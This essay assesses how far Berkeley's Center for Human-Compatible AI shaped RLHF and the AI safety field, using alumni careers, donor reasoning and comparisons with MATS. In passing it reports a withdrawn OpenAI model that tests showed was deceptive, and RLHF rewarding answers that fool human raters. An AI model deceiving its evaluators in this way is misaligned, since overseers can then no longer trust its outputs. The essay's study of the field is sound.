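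Saying Christiano "invented" the method also gives him a little too much credit. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas were training agents with people's ratings by 2009, and in 2011 Riad Akrour and colleagues in France published a method that used comparisons. Khanh Nguyen also brought experience of the method to CHAI, having used human ratings to train programs that generate text before he became a postdoc there.

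Those who would give CHAI some credit can point to a common origin in inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of a 2000 paper by Russell and Andrew Ng. In this method, a machine watches what people do and infers what reward they seem to be pursuing. Abbeel later used similar methods to teach helicopters aerobatics from a pilot's demonstrations. RLHF also infers a reward from people's behavior, in this case their choices between answers, and then trains a machine to earn it. The 2017 paper cited Russell among those who had warned about machines with the wrong objectives.

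But these ideas come mostly from work Russell and Abbeel did before CHAI existed. The formula usually used to relate a person's choices to the value of each option dates back further, to statisticians in the 1950s.

According to Russell, CHAI researchers proved that many of the problems studied by other AI safety groups can be understood as assistance games. RLHF can be described as an assistance game in which the person can only compare answers. This description may help show what RLHF leaves out, but it isn't strong evidence of CHAI's influence, because a sufficiently general theory would cover RLHF no matter who had invented it.

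The center's own description of its approach gives a better test. Russell wrote that the machine should keep learning what people want while it is in use. In standard RLHF, developers collect most of the ratings before release, turn them into a reward and train the model to maximize it. Although a chatbot can still learn what its user wants during a conversation, the training looks more like what Russell calls the standard model than like the approach he proposed to replace it.

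Researchers at the center have treated RLHF as a rival. *AssistanceZero* criticizes it for rewarding answers that fool the people rating them and for giving a model little reason to ask what the user means, and expresses the hope that assistance games will eventually replace it in training language models. It would therefore be odd to count the spread of RLHF as a success for CHAI. CHAI's influence is easier to see in the criticism of RLHF, such as the 2023 paper on its limitations that Hadfield-Menell, Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Biyik helped to write.

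Russell doesn't speak as if the industry had adopted his ideas. In February 2026 he warned that technology executives were playing "Russian roulette" with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). That fall OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an October interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

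Of his contributions, the term "value alignment" may have spread the furthest. According to InternetUA's summary of the interview, he first used it in 2014 and now regrets it because people take it to mean perfect alignment, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

Russell also criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He would prefer that governments certify models before companies can sell them, as they do with passenger aircraft. A regulator could require certification without requiring assistance games, but a company would have to show that its own method works.

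## How much of the pattern can be credited to the center

Former CHAI students lead safety research at Google DeepMind, teach at MIT and Princeton, and run two well-known AI safety nonprofits. It is tempting to conclude that the center shaped the field, but a list of jobs can't show that by itself. The conclusion also requires that:

- without CHAI, these people would have been less likely to work on AI safety, or would have been worse at it;
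- they were at the center long enough, and early enough in their careers, for it to affect them;
- CHAI made the difference, and not an outside adviser, a book or another program;
- their employers couldn't have hired someone equally good.

### What students already wanted

Berkeley admits very strong applicants, and most of them would probably have found good jobs wherever they studied. Some chose CHAI because they already cared about AI safety, so they might have entered the field anyway.

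*How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people, five of whom spent time at CHAI. Three of the five (Alex Turner, Scott Emmons and Stephen Casper) turned toward AI safety after reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Turner read it in 2017, a year before he first came to CHAI as an intern. Dan Hendrycks went into AI instead of financial trading because of advice he got in his first year of college. Daniel Filan, who wasn't among the eleven, had also worked on AI safety with researchers outside Berkeley.

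Vael Gates is the clear exception, with the best claim to have entered AI safety through CHAI. Gates came to Berkeley in 2016 to study neuroscience, became interested in CHAI because of its work on models of human thinking, and learned about AI safety there. But only one project in Gates's doctorate was about safety, and Gates asked not to be considered an AI safety researcher. Gates went on to build the field's community rather than do technical research.

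CHAI may still have had a large effect on people who were already interested in safety. Turner's doctorate, at another university, was originally unrelated to safety, and he changed both his subject and his supervisor to work on it. His internship at CHAI, among people already doing safety research, may have made that easier, although in the interview he doesn't credit CHAI with the change.

It can also be hard to tell whether students brought an interest to the center or developed it there. Smitha Milli had worked on when robots should disobey instructions before starting a doctorate, which would have looked like a prior interest on an application. But according to CHAI's *Spotlights*, an early set of student profiles, Milli did that work as a Berkeley undergraduate with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell, so the interest may have come from the center.

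CHAI could even have delayed some students by five years, if they would otherwise have gone straight to a safety nonprofit. One reader of the interviews commented that some safety researchers think a doctorate takes too long, gives little feedback on what is useful for safety and rewards less relevant work.

### Time at the center

Sadigh's doctorate overlapped with CHAI for only about a year, and Hadfield-Menell's for about four of its seven years. Hadfield-Menell's best-known work, the paper introducing the assistance game, dates from June 9, 2016, almost three months before the center opened. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation written for donors, nevertheless counts the paper among CHAI's most important achievements.

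Hadfield-Menell's research turned toward AI safety after he came to Berkeley, so his advisers, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, probably changed his career. They would still have been at Berkeley if the center had never opened. Russell's influence as a professor should therefore be counted separately from what CHAI added.

Shah joined partway through his doctorate because, according to CHAI, he had become convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. The center can't take credit for that conviction unless people there helped persuade him. But it let him act on it by changing subjects without leaving Berkeley or starting again.

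| Person | Time at CHAI | Where the interest in AI safety came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | About 1 year of a 5-year doctorate | Not on record |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | About 4 years of 7 | Berkeley, before the center opened |
| Rohin Shah | About 3 years of 6 | Convinced before he joined |
| Vael Gates | Nearly all of a 5-year doctorate | CHAI |
| Smitha Milli | 5 years, after undergraduate research | Possibly CHAI |
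| Dan Hendrycks | 4 years | Advised to go into AI in college |
| Alex Turner | An internship, then about a year as a postdoc | Reading, before the internship |

### Advisers and other programs

Even a student who spent a whole doctorate at CHAI may have learned most from someone outside its core faculty. Hendrycks's main advisers, Song and Steinhardt, weren't core faculty, and Watkins had one adviser outside CHAI. Mohan came as a postdoc after a doctorate with Judea Pearl, and Biyik after one with Sadigh.

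Several programs can also count the same person as a success. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours' careers advice online before university. Brewer then joined Oxford's effective altruism group, whose members try to do as much good as they can, and completed research fellowships at ERA in Cambridge and at GovAI. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes Brewer, and the other three could reasonably do the same. If all four claimed full credit, their combined totals would count one grantmaker four times.

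### The same jobs from two different effects

As an illustration with an invented percentage, suppose 18 people train at a center and each then has a 70 percent chance of a career in AI safety. On average, 12.6 of them would have one. The center's effect depends on what their chances would have been without it.

| Chance without the training | Chance with it | Expected safety careers | Additional safety careers |
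|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 12.6 | 18 × 0.30 = 5.4 |
| 65% | 70% | 12.6 | 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 |

The list of jobs is the same in both cases, but the center's effect is six times larger in one than in the other. If the $17.1 million in Open Philanthropy grants counted by the EA Forum had only trained these 18 people, each additional researcher would have cost about $3.2 million with the larger effect and $19 million with the smaller one. The real cost was lower because the grants also supported research and trained other people.

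80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* makes a similar calculation for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students have full-time jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of them about 10 percent more likely to join it, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10 percent is an assumption, and at 1 percent the estimate would fall to about 10 careers.

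Even when CHAI adds a researcher to the field, that person's employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. 80,000 Hours thinks this is often untrue in AI safety, because few applicants have the skills employers want and the best candidate may be much better than the next. Universities have less trouble filling faculty posts. MIT would have found another computer scientist, but perhaps not one who wanted to run a group on AI alignment.

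### What people say changed their plans

Respondents gave CHAI little credit in the largest survey of how people entered the field. Asya Bergal describes this 2023 survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). It covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, many of them in AI safety. They listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing any suggestions.

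| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 3% |
| MATS | 2% |
| CHAI | Not in the published list |

The smallest entries in the full list have five people each, so probably few people, if any, named CHAI. Nine named the Future of Humanity Institute, another university research center.

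This is weaker evidence against CHAI than it looks, because the center trains few people. It is unknown how many of the 329 had studied there, but if 15 had, a third of them would have had to name CHAI for it to reach five. The question also favors influences that reach people early. People can join a student club at 18, but they have usually chosen a subject by the time they start a doctorate. A good doctorate might make someone a much better safety researcher without being the reason they became one.

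Bergal helps distribute Coefficient Giving's money for developing people in the field, and 60 percent of respondents named something her team was funding. That result supports her case for more such funding, but it depends on how well respondents can judge what would have happened to them otherwise, which nobody can observe. Someone who read *Superintelligence* after a friend recommended it might credit the book, the friend or neither.

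Gates interviewed AI researchers about the risks of AI and later wrote to 86 of them, receiving 82 replies. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it led them to do something new at work. None of that 15 percent had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. If one interview can have these effects, several years at CHAI could plausibly do much more. But far fewer researchers reported doing something new at work than reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and doing something new at work is a much smaller step than changing careers.

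### Why funders supported CHAI

In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, which explains the launch grant, Open Philanthropy hoped the center would make AI safety easier to learn about, let existing safety researchers spend more time on it, and establish their work as part of mainstream AI. Open Philanthropy had also been studying how donors build new fields and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centers.

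Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these predictions were uncertain. It gave a 50 percent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It did not forecast graduates' careers.

Open Philanthropy continued to support CHAI, with $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs and a renewal now worth $11,955,246 over five years. It also gave $500,000 for interns through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The renewal suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but its announcement describes CHAI's plans for the money without saying what the earlier grant had achieved.

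Founders Pledge cited careers as evidence, noting that CHAI's alumni had "placed very well", with positions at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. The graduates who went to Princeton, MIT and DeepMind were Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Shah, all of whom had started at Berkeley by 2014. CHAI may have helped them, but it can't have been why they came to Berkeley.

Founders Pledge's support is also less independent than it seems. It deferred to Daniel Dewey, who investigated Open Philanthropy's $200,000 grant to the center, on whether CHAI was helping the field grow. Founders Pledge described Open Philanthropy as its research partner and disclosed receiving unrelated grants from it. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate more to charity, then recommended CHAI based on Founders Pledge's evaluation. Much of the judgment behind all three organizations' support therefore came from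 Open Philanthropy, though a donor might have thought that each had reached its own conclusion.

Giving What We Can no longer recommends CHAI because its policy changed, not because it found that CHAI had become less effective. It explains in *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* that it now relies only on evaluators whose methods it has investigated.

### MATS and other routes into the field

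Comparing CHAI with shorter programs could show whether a doctorate there is an unusually reliable route into AI safety. Of the shorter programs, the mentoring program MATS has published the most about its alumni. On a strict count, nine of the 18 former students and postdocs on CHAI's roster have a job mainly about AI safety, or had one until 2026: Shah, Turner and Toyer at companies, the five at nonprofits, and Hadfield-Menell. The share of MATS alumni in such jobs is higher.

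| | CHAI doctorate | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five or six years | About two months, with an extension for some |
| Intake | Berkeley's ordinary graduate admissions | About 2,200 applicants for 120 offers in summer 2026 |
| Participants' pay | Research grants, fellowships or teaching | $4,800 a month in summer 2023 |
| Outcomes known | 18 people on the roster, including three postdocs | 72 alumni who answered a 2024 survey |
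| Working on AI safety | 50%, on a strict count | 78%, by their own description |

The 78 percent comes from a survey that only 46 percent of alumni answered. The true share could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of the others worked on AI safety, to about 90 percent, if all of them did. MATS also counts independent researchers, who made up 29 percent of respondents, and some of them may have been between jobs.

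The programs also admit people at different stages. Of the MATS alumni who answered, 20 percent already had a doctorate and another 40 percent had a master's degree. People apply to MATS because they want to work on AI safety, while some CHAI students came for robotics or cognitive science. MATS could therefore have a higher share of its alumni in safety jobs even if it changed fewer people's plans.

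MATS is much cheaper per person. Two months' stipend at the 2023 rate cost $9,600, not counting mentors, staff or office space. A five-year doctorate lasts 30 times as long, and two months is enough time for a project but not a thesis. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 participants. Some of those participants were still studying for degrees elsewhere, so MATS shares the credit for them with their universities.

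MATS asked its alumni what would have happened without the program. Of those who had published, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, but "possibly" could mean almost any likelihood. One respondent said that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, wouldn't exist without MATS. That is a larger claim than any CHAI graduate has made for the center. But according to Bergal, Apollo's founder received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, then took a master's degree and started a doctorate to prepare for AI safety work. He had therefore chosen the field years before MATS, though the program may have determined what he founded.

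In a later survey of MATS alumni, 32 people said the program improved their research or technical skills, the most common answer. Thirty said it strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on how much the program helped. The distinction between skills and credentials matters for CHAI too, because better skills add to what the field can do, while a famous name on a résumé may only affect which of two equally good people gets the job.

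MATS could estimate its effect on careers much better by comparing the last applicants to receive offers with the first people on the waiting list. The two groups would be similar before the program, so later differences between them would probably be due to it. CHAI can't do this for doctoral students because Berkeley admits them, but it could for interns and postdocs, whom it chooses itself. Following the careers of candidates it narrowly rejected would help CHAI estimate its effect more than a longer list of alumni would.

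The other routes have less systematic records. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows but names the jobs of only 27, chosen because they work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. One former fellow wrote that they very probably wouldn't have their current job without the fellowship. Such statements are useful evidence about individuals but don't give a success rate.

Harvard's AI safety student group is the cheapest of these routes. Bergal lists eight people whose work she considers important, and two are former members of the group. One, Gabe, joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival, and later went to OpenAI. The other, Adam, met the head of Redwood Research at one of the group's retreats, did MATS at Redwood and stayed there. The group introduced Adam to the field, but he got his research training at Redwood. CHAI's role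 is more like Redwood's than the student group's, which may be why few people say CHAI brought them into the field.

### An academic home for AI safety

The strongest argument for crediting CHAI is that it gave AI safety a recognized place at a leading university when hardly any had one. According to 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017. By the 2020–21 academic year, CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students. Even if most of them would have entered the field eventually, a few additional researchers mattered much more then than they would now.

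There is good evidence that the center wouldn't have opened in 2016 without its main donor, Open Philanthropy. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed or soon to be. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a center without substantial new money, and knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. He had applied for a large federal grant, so CHAI might have opened later. But his group would have been much smaller in the meantime, and might not have had room for Shah when Shah wanted to change subjects.

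Russell's reputation also mattered. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the dangers of advanced AI. Students who wanted to write a thesis on a subject that many professors considered science fiction could now point to Russell, whose textbook was the standard one in the field. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted three early papers by CHAI researchers, which made it easier to argue that this was ordinary computer science. This probably also helped some students at other universities, where skeptical advisers agreed to safety projects because Berkeley had a center for them. Those students wouldn't appear on any list of CHAI's alumni, so such a list could understate the center's influence as well as exaggerate it.

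People could always enter AI safety without a CHAI doctorate. An employee who surveyed 24 of Anthropic's technical staff found that 12 had doctorates, none of them in machine learning. But someone who wanted to study AI safety at a university in 2017 and couldn't join CHAI had few alternatives. An equally able student has many more options now. Two organizations that train people for the field told 80,000 Hours that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The center therefore probably makes less difference to each person it trains now than it did to Gates.
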